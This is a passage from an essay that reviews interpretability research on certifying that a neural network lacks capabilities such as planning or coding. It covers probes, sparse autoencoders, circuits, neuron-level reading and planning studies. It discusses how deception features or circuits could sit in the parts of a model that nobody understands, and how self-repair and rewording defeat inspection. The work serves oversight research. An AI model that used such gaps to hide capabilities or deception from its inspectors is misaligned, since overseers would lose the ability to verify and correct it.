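| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting that information did not harm the model's performance. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting grammatical relations also did a lot of damage, but this shows little, because the method deleted 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion.

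These figures come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so even a deletion with no effect doesn't show that no part of the network uses the information.

The result also depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions instead of the older method's 360. The largest effect was in layer 11 with LEACE, compared with layer 6 with the older method. They also used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a larger language model. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions left it at 0.69. An earlier erasure method raised it to 3.24, probably because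 it also damaged other information.

Othello networks show that a network can have a capability without relying on the information a probe looks for, or have the information without the capability. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could partly read the board from its activations, but changing that information did not affect its moves in the way expected if the network relied on it. Othello-GPT tracks the board almost perfectly, but it was trained on random games, so a readable board is no evidence that it can play to win.

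The opposite case, in which a probe fails but the network has the capability, matters more for certifying absence. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, Othello-GPT often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. They suggest that the network may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. If so, even a correct finding that a layer doesn't represent the full board would not show that the network can't work out the legal moves there.

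## How much of a network feature and circuit studies cover

A probe tests for one thing a researcher chose in advance, and Othello-GPT shows how easily a reasonable choice can be wrong. A more ambitious plan, often called enumerative safety, is to list everything in the network and check that nothing on the list is dangerous.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought that being able to go through all of the model's features would be a big step toward that. They expected some features to represent bad behavior, since a model that represents the world will represent that too, so they suggested aiming for subtler claims, for example that the deception features play no part in certain circuits.

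To do this, the drone inspector would need a complete list of features, because a feature for Python code could be among any missing ones. The labels would have to be correct, even on unusual inputs. The inspector would also need to know what the features do in combination, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. A route planner, for example, might consist of ordinary features for places and distances, connected in the right way.

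### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The best-known measurements of coverage date from 2024 and concern models that are now obsolete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in those activations. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 12 million ever became active. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

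The missing features tended to be for rare concepts. A dictionary with N active entries was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared at least about once in N tokens. For a dictionary with 12 million active entries, the threshold was about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active entries. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

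The dictionary also depends on which inputs the researchers run. If the inspector trained one on camera frames from ordinary flights, any features for Python would stay inactive and the dictionary would never learn them. To find an unused capability this way, the inspector has to guess which inputs would activate it and supply them, although the list was meant to make such guesses unnecessary.

Researchers can also measure what is missing by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and testing how well it predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting a single sparse autoencoder usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. OpenAI researchers reported that year that GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million entries inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its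 computing power. Many capabilities appear only late in training, so the missing part could matter a great deal to an inspector even when the average loss looks small.

Larger dictionaries may not fix all of this. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the error, which is the difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. A linear formula applied to the original activations predicted about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size, so the error isn't just random noise. Large dictionaries also mostly had high error on the same passages as small ones. The half that the formula couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, so adding entries would probably do less to reduce it.

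It is also unclear whether a network has one correct list of features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and only about 30% of the features matched. Different autoencoders may divide up the same activations in equally valid ways. If so, the absence of a planning feature from one of them is weak evidence that the network cannot plan.

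Sensible labels don't show that a dictionary has captured what a network learned, either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. The inspector could compare the controller with an untrained copy, as in probing studies. If the copy's dictionary looks just as orderly, the order is not evidence that the inspector has captured what the controller learned.

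### Circuits explain some prompts, and backups hide from them

Researchers also trace circuits, because a list of features doesn't show how they work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable network of 30 million features. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features had influenced which others in producing the answer.

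They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph captured only part of the computation, so this doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model. On each prompt, they added back the difference between the replacement model and the original as an unexplained error term. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information, without explaining what produced them. In a smaller test model, a replacement without these corrections chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

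Circuit studies can also miss components that become important only after others fail. Researchers first noticed this in 2022, in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences with the right name. When they disabled the three heads that did most to copy the name into the answer, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) found such self-repair in several model families and on ordinary text, although it was noisy and usually incomplete.

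Self-repair is a particular problem for claims of absence. Suppose the drone company finds a circuit for route planning, deletes it and tells the inspector that the controller can no longer plan. Backup components may have taken over the planning, and a study of the intact network would have missed them because they did almost nothing before the deletion. The inspector would have to test the network again after each deletion, since removing one backup may reveal another.

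### How faithful is the replacement?

Even a complete dictionary of a network's features would mislead an inspector if the features stopped responding when someone reworded a prompt. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this in five open models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The replacement networks were sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which take the input of an MLP block and approximate its output using a few active features.

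They altered sentences by replacing one word with a synonym, by replacing all the content words before a chosen target word, or by having a language model rephrase the sentence around the target word. Then they compared the 20 most active features before and after. The table shows roughly how many of the 20 stayed among the most active, in the layer where the fewest did.

| Model | Replacement network | After one synonym | After a full rephrasing |
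|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 16 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 15 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 13 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | sparse autoencoder | 14 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 13 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 14 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 14 | 7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 11 | 4 |

These counts are approximate conversions of average overlap scores. They are also optimistic, because a better attack might lower the overlap further. But the replacement networks don't cause all of the change. Swapping one word for a synonym changed the underlying model's next-token prediction 21% of the time, so some of its features should have changed.

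In one example, an auditor reads the features to decide whether a request is dangerous. The request asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" have biological labels. Ladner and Althoff then searched the range of activations that replacing "someone" with a synonym could produce, and found a point where all four biological features dropped out of the top eight. The search could blend the activations of several rewordings, so this exact result may not correspond to any actual sentence. It still shows that a small change in activations can change the labels the auditor sees.

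Attacks can only show that a replacement is unfaithful, so Ladner and Althoff also developed a way to prove a limit on the gap. For a transcoder, they want the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(h)-\text{TC}(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal{H}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of activations that covers many rewordings of a sentence, and the double bars mean the largest difference in any single output number. For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is between the activations and their rebuilt version. The proof goes like this:

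1. Run reworded versions of the sentence through the model, record the activations at one layer, and draw a box around them, so that each activation has a lowest and a highest value.
2. Work out the range of inputs that each feature can receive from anywhere in the box.
3. Replace each feature's bent or curved response with a straight line and an error band wide enough to contain it. If a feature has a ReLU response and its input $x$ lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output is always between $0.75x$ and $0.75x+0.75$.
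4. Do the same for the original MLP block and subtract one result from the other. Whatever the two straight-line parts have in common cancels, and the rest gives a limit on the difference.
5. Repeat the check with different values of $\delta$ to find the smallest one that it can prove.

The proof gives an upper limit on the true gap, and the largest difference an attack finds gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap isn't only due to a weak proof method. In layer 1, the sparse autoencoder typically stayed within 1 of every activation, which is about as much as the model's own activations moved when a sentence was reworded.

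Ladner and Althoff shrank the gap by retraining GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6 to reduce the provable error. The upper limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 under rewording if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, they could prove this for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features. The other 17 or 18 might also stay, but they couldn't prove it. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly because GPT-2 itself isn't very robust.

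This is the closest anyone has come to a formal guarantee for feature studies, but it is still far from a certificate of absence. Each proof covers one layer and the neighborhood of one sentence. Connecting the proofs into one for the whole model would require larger boxes, about five times larger at layer 6. Ladner and Althoff point out that a faithful replacement can also be incomplete, because a dictionary with too few features may never represent an unsafe one. They add that a gap that stays large despite training is a sign of this, so an inspector might at least get a warning.

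### The case for reading the neurons directly

All of these problems come from studying a replacement. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers mostly don't need one. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was among the first researchers to present evidence that neurons are too tangled to read.

If he is right, part of the inspector's problem is solved, because anyone who holds the weights has a complete list of the network's neurons, while nobody has a complete list of its features. Studying neurons also introduces no reconstruction error, because they are the network's own units.

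Researchers stopped studying networks neuron by neuron because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in the early image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts where those concepts don't interfere with each other. If so, the mix of concepts in any one neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

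Cammarata now thinks that they misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. When he retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. He repeated this with versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

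He explains most of the remaining mixtures by how neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects were unrelated.

Estimates of how much of a language model's neuron activity is interpretable have risen sharply. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

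*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, supports him. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what the neurons do. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. The second model could also write passages that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

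In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and contributes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's 2025 case studies using ordinary neurons, without training a replacement network, and gets similar results.

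### How much 2–4% is

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, for a total of 1,638,400 neurons and, at two poles per neuron, 3,276,800 poles. If 2–4% of the poles are not yet understood, that leaves about 66,000 to 131,000 of them. Another 229,000 or so have two functions. A handful of attention heads is enough to switch GPT-2's answer in the name task, and changing 16 numbers more than tripled a small Qwen model's mathematics score. The poles that are not yet understood could hold many mechanisms of that size.

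Cammarata treats the percentages as approximate and included them partly because early readers wanted a rough number. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far into the weak activations researchers look. For strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

*Media Monitor* also reports sharp replies to the essay from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly.

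Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 96–98% are so far apart that they probably measure different things. Cammarata counts poles whose function somebody can describe. Someone could describe every neuron in a network and still not know how millions of them work together to produce an answer, and Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations matter. Combinations may be most of the inspector's problem, because there is no reason to expect a neuron whose function is "planning". The neuron counts also leave out the attention heads.

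*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the finding that a few strong activations account for most of a model's performance. It applied the same test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. An inspector would therefore have to read more neurons per token in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear.

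A network can also lose an entire capability while its average loss rises only slightly. Suppose code makes up 1% of the test text. If switching off the weak activations nearly quadrupled the loss on code and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only about 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues report modest effects on the model's capabilities, so this probably didn't happen to any capability they tested. But an inspector is looking for a rare capability, and average loss on ordinary text is a poor way to detect one.

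testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a similar point about the prompts. Researchers want interpretability to warn them about unexpected behavior, so it matters whether the descriptions still hold on unusual text. The post asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. A neuron could have a second job that appears only on text like this. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. They found that one, but the same neuron could pass a test against random text with its second role undiscovered.

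### Making networks easier to take apart

Developers could also train a network so that it has fewer connections to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

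For a set of simple tasks, the researchers deleted as much of each network as they could without ruining its performance on the task. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that remained for this task was small enough to explain completely. Two neurons detect quotation marks and tell single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

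Gao and colleagues estimated that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method might still be practical for a drone controller, but only if the company trained it this way from the start. The researchers also explained circuits only for tasks they had chosen. They didn't show that the rest of the network contained no other circuits, which a certificate of absence would require.

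Parameter decomposition works on networks that someone has already trained. Instead of dividing up the activations, researchers write the weights as a sum of simpler components:

$$W=W_1+W_2+\dots+W_C$$

The components are trained so that each input needs only a few of them and removing the others hardly changes the output. This helps in finding unused capabilities. If a network has machinery for writing code but nobody gives it any code, that machinery never shows up in the activations, but it is still in the weights and so must be in the sum of the components. The inspector could see how much of the network the tests never used. Working out what the unused part does would be harder, because the method relies on inputs to separate the components.

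The first studies of parameter decomposition, in 2025, mostly used very small networks. In *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he expects the method to be useful for studying attention. He sees it as one tool among several and doesn't expect any single method to replace the others.

### Would understanding 99.9% be enough?

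If these methods keep improving, researchers may eventually understand nearly all of a large model. The deception circuit that Nanda worried about in his 2025 essay could still be in the part they don't understand. If that part were 0.1% of Qwen3-32B, it would be about 3,300 poles or 33 million weights, depending on which is counted.

In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. The reader hoped that the understood part would still be useful enough to automate research or oversee other models. The drone company, for example, could rebuild its controller from the parts it understands, fly the rebuilt version, and ask the inspector to certify it. It would no longer have to show that the original controller can't plan.

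Another participant agreed in principle but thought researchers were nowhere near this point. The participant knew of no explanation that had accounted for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

A further reply questioned what it means to "understand" a model. A sparse autoencoder's features have exact strengths as well as labels, and the strengths can carry information that the labels don't mention. Researchers may also be slightly wrong about what a feature means. If so, a network rebuilt from "understood" features could still contain the hidden capability. Even with a stricter definition, 99.9% of a model would probably include a very long list of minor rules of thumb, and rules that make sense individually might combine in ways nobody expected. The reply put the chance that a superintelligence could hide something from people this way at more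 than 0.1%, but called this point pedantic compared with the practical difficulty of understanding so much of a model.

Researchers could test a version of the proposal now by switching off the 2–4% of poles in Qwen3-32B that Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand, then checking a wide range of capabilities. If the model got much worse, that would mean it relies heavily on those poles. If it hardly changed, developers could leave them out with little loss of capability, but an inspector would still have to find out what the other three million poles can do together.

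## Searches for planning, language and coding inside trained networks

If planning always left the same trace inside a network, an inspector could look for that trace without understanding the whole network. If the trace was missing, the inspector could conclude that the network probably can't plan. Researchers have found planning in networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write verse, so there are now several cases to compare.

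### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters and picks a move in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It might do this by working out future moves or by using rules of thumb about the current position.

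The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so every square has its own activations. Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle and replaced one square's activations with those from the changed board.

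The most revealing square was the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Pasting there in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the square of the first move and the one that differed between the boards, gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

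One attention head often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set one attention value in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In over a tenth of the puzzles, this single change cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5. A probe also identified the square of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy.

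This evidence of look-ahead is strong, but it covers only hard puzzles that the network solves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, and that how far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles where learned preferences override the look-ahead in the final output. An inspector could therefore miss the look-ahead by testing the wrong positions or by examining only the moves the network chooses.

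### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

Sokoban is closer to the drone's situation. An agent moves around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned from rewards and had no built-in model of the game. Guez and colleagues (2019) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) had already found that such agents do better with extra time to compute, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

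Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes had only 160 parameters each but did far better than probes given the board itself.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first version would not have worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as they should if the agent was improving its plan.

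To check whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They tried to make the agent take the long route by adding the probes' directions to its activations, and compared this with adding random directions. The table shows how often the agent took the long route.

| Layer | Long walk, probe directions | Long walk, random directions | Long push, probe directions | Long push, random directions |
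|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So a controller can learn to plan even if nobody built a planner into it. The drone company might sincerely but wrongly believe that its network only reacts to what the camera shows.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known case of planning in a language model comes from the circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. They asked the model to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. It normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, so the model hadn't just picked a rhyme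 at the end of the line.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a simpler way to look for such plans in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, as Anthropic explains, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some point in the future. It rests on one matrix per layer:

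$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. They multiply a layer's activations by the resulting matrix, then convert the result into words the same way the network converts its last layer. This gives a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

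For a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the ending became "morning light".

The lens also shows reasoning steps that the model never writes down. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in its middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

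Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* that smaller models also plan rhymes. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference in activations at the end of the first line, then added it to steer the model from one sound to the other. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original.

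That alone doesn't show planning, because a model could write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme and use the first line only to pick the last word. Maar and colleagues therefore deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely.

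### What the plans have in common

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning in a way that fits most of these cases. The network must have an internal representation of a later word, and that representation must cause the network to produce both the word and a context that leads up to it. Reading the later word from the activations isn't enough to show planning. A probe could easily predict the next output of a network that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that network doesn't need a plan.

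In their clearest example, which is very short, Qwen3-14B has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", and features for "accountant" make it choose "an" instead of "a".

| Network | What it represents in advance | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | Where a later move will land | The activations for that square |
| Sokoban agent | Directions of later steps and pushes | The activations for each square, in all three layers |
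| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Possible rhyme words | The line break before the second line |
| Gemma 2 9B | The sound of the rhyme | The last word of the first line, and the line break |
| Qwen3-14B | The noun after "a" or "an" | The word just before the article |

In every row, something in the activations represents a later output, and changing it changes what the network does. This describes what a plan does, but an inspector still wouldn't know where to look or what to look for, because the plans have no direction, layer or type of component in common. In each study, the researchers started with a good idea of what the network would be planning, such as a square on the board or a rhyme.

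Even a single network may use different mechanisms to plan for different tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme plan. In four examples, pasting in those heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced 59–93% of the effect of steering. The same heads had little effect when the model planned the answer to a question, for which a different head seemed to matter. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, rather than acquiring a single general ability.

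The inspector could train probes to predict where the drone will be in ten seconds. But the network might store the drone's route as a series of turns or landmarks, and then the probes could fail for the same reason that linear probes for color failed on Othello-GPT.

### Studies that found little or no planning

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measures preparation for later words without assuming what form it takes inside the network. In normal training, an error in predicting one word also adjusts the calculations the network did at earlier words, so the network can learn to prepare for what comes later. Wu and colleagues trained some networks with this influence blocked, so each calculation was trained only to help predict the next word. If these networks do nearly as well as normal ones, preparing for later words can't help much.

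They first checked the method on an artificial task that is very hard without preparation. The normal networks had errors below 0.1. Those with the influence blocked had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, and always answering zero would give 1.26. On ordinary text, the difference was small:

| Network of the same size as GPT-2 small | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| No training to prepare for later words | 3.40 |
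| No access to earlier words | 5.33 |

Most of the information needed to predict later words therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the next one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports this with evidence from features inside Gemma 2. Features that the model seems to compute for later words were less useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead than features that help predict the next word.

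Of all the researchers discussed here, Wu and colleagues have the best basis for a negative conclusion. Their comparison covers every form of preparation that training could produce, including forms nobody has thought of, and they showed that it detects preparation when it exists. But it measures average loss, so preparation that matters only rarely would hardly affect the result. The tests that switched off weak neurons had the same limitation.

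The comparison also measures only what a network prepares at one word for use at later ones, so it wouldn't detect planning within a single pass, which is what Leela does. Wu and colleagues found that this preparation became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. To use the method on the drone's controller, the inspector would need the company's training data and enough computing power to retrain the network.

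Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for individual plans instead. They count a feature as part of a plan if it meets two conditions:

1. It promotes a specific later word.
2. Suppressing it early changes the next word and at least one other word along the way, and removes the later word from the text.

If a feature affects the later word only just before the model writes it, they call this improvising.

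Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a couplet about a carrot to complete, and it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of their conditions for planning. Features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised rather than planned.

I think this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a prompt with 100 positions has more than 40 million combinations of layer, feature and position to test. Nainani and colleagues narrowed these to between 20,000 and 30,000 that together reproduced at least 60% of the model's prediction, so part of the prediction remained unexplained. They took features only from MLP blocks, using sparse autoencoders trained on a different version of the model.

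The first condition may also be too narrow, because it would exclude a model that plans to end on a certain sound but hasn't chosen a word. Nainani and colleagues found features for sounds in the circuit, and Maar and colleagues found plans for sounds in every model they tested, including the larger Gemma 2 9B.

Two studies of Qwen3 models reached different conclusions about whether the models prepare for a rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the models toward a new rhyme, the larger ones produced it about 40% of the time. But the steered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so the models seemed to choose a rhyme without preparing for it. Maar and colleagues did find preparation. The results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen steered with features selected by a rule that missed many relevant ones, whereas Maar and colleagues used the whole difference in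 activations.

Some negative results don't carry over to other models or tasks. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared how well probes could read the upcoming rhyme in Gemma 3 models at the line break and at the first word after it. The probes were more accurate at the line break, by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared for tokens much further ahead. An inspector who tested a model only on grammar could therefore miss its ability to plan routes.

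A network can also start to form a plan that is too weak to succeed. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often wrote "a" where they should have written "an". When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the planning features in the failed cases by five, the models got many more of them right. A behavioral test would have missed these weak plans, and so would an internal test that counted only plans strong enough to change the output.

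These studies show that a particular method found little or no planning in particular models on particular tasks, and none of them claims that a model can't plan.

### Language and coding

Researchers have been finding parts of neural networks that handle language for at least a decade. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets, negation and sentence structure. Tracking any one of these is a small part of using language, and a network without that ability could still write well.

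Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used a test from neuroscience to try to locate the units that process language as a whole. In each language model, they looked for units that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. Switching off a small share of these units badly damaged performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did not.

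This is good evidence that language ability is partly concentrated in certain units, but it would be hard to turn into a test for absence. Some units in any network will respond more to sentences than others do, so the drone's controller would also have a "top 1%". To show that those units support language, the inspector would have to switch them off and see the network's use of language get worse, which is possible only after getting the network to use language.

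For coding, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on programming errors in several programming languages. When they increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots (2024) removed neurons that mattered more for code than for other text. The models became much worse at predicting code, and less so at predicting other text. But a model's ability to predict the next token of a program is much easier to measure than its ability to write a program that works.

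Nainani and colleagues' experiments show how specific the mechanisms for coding can be. Among 60 short Python problems that Gemma 2 2B solved, they found planning in 13 and improvising in 11, and reached no verdict on the other 36. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to add an instruction containing the number 1, which is how Python refers to the second item. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

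Removing that feature broke one program but didn't remove the model's ability to code. The model without instruction training solved all 11 problems where the instruction-trained model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where it planned. "Coding" seems to cover many mechanisms that can be present or missing separately, so finding that one is missing does little to show that the model can't code.

### Could there be a part that every general network needs?

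If generality comes from the way many parts combine, it may not be located in any particular part of the network. The separate circuits for rhymes and answers in Gemma 2 9B suggest this, as do the features for ordinary words in the planning circuits. The feature for "accountant", for example, represents accountants in general and becomes part of a plan only through its connections.

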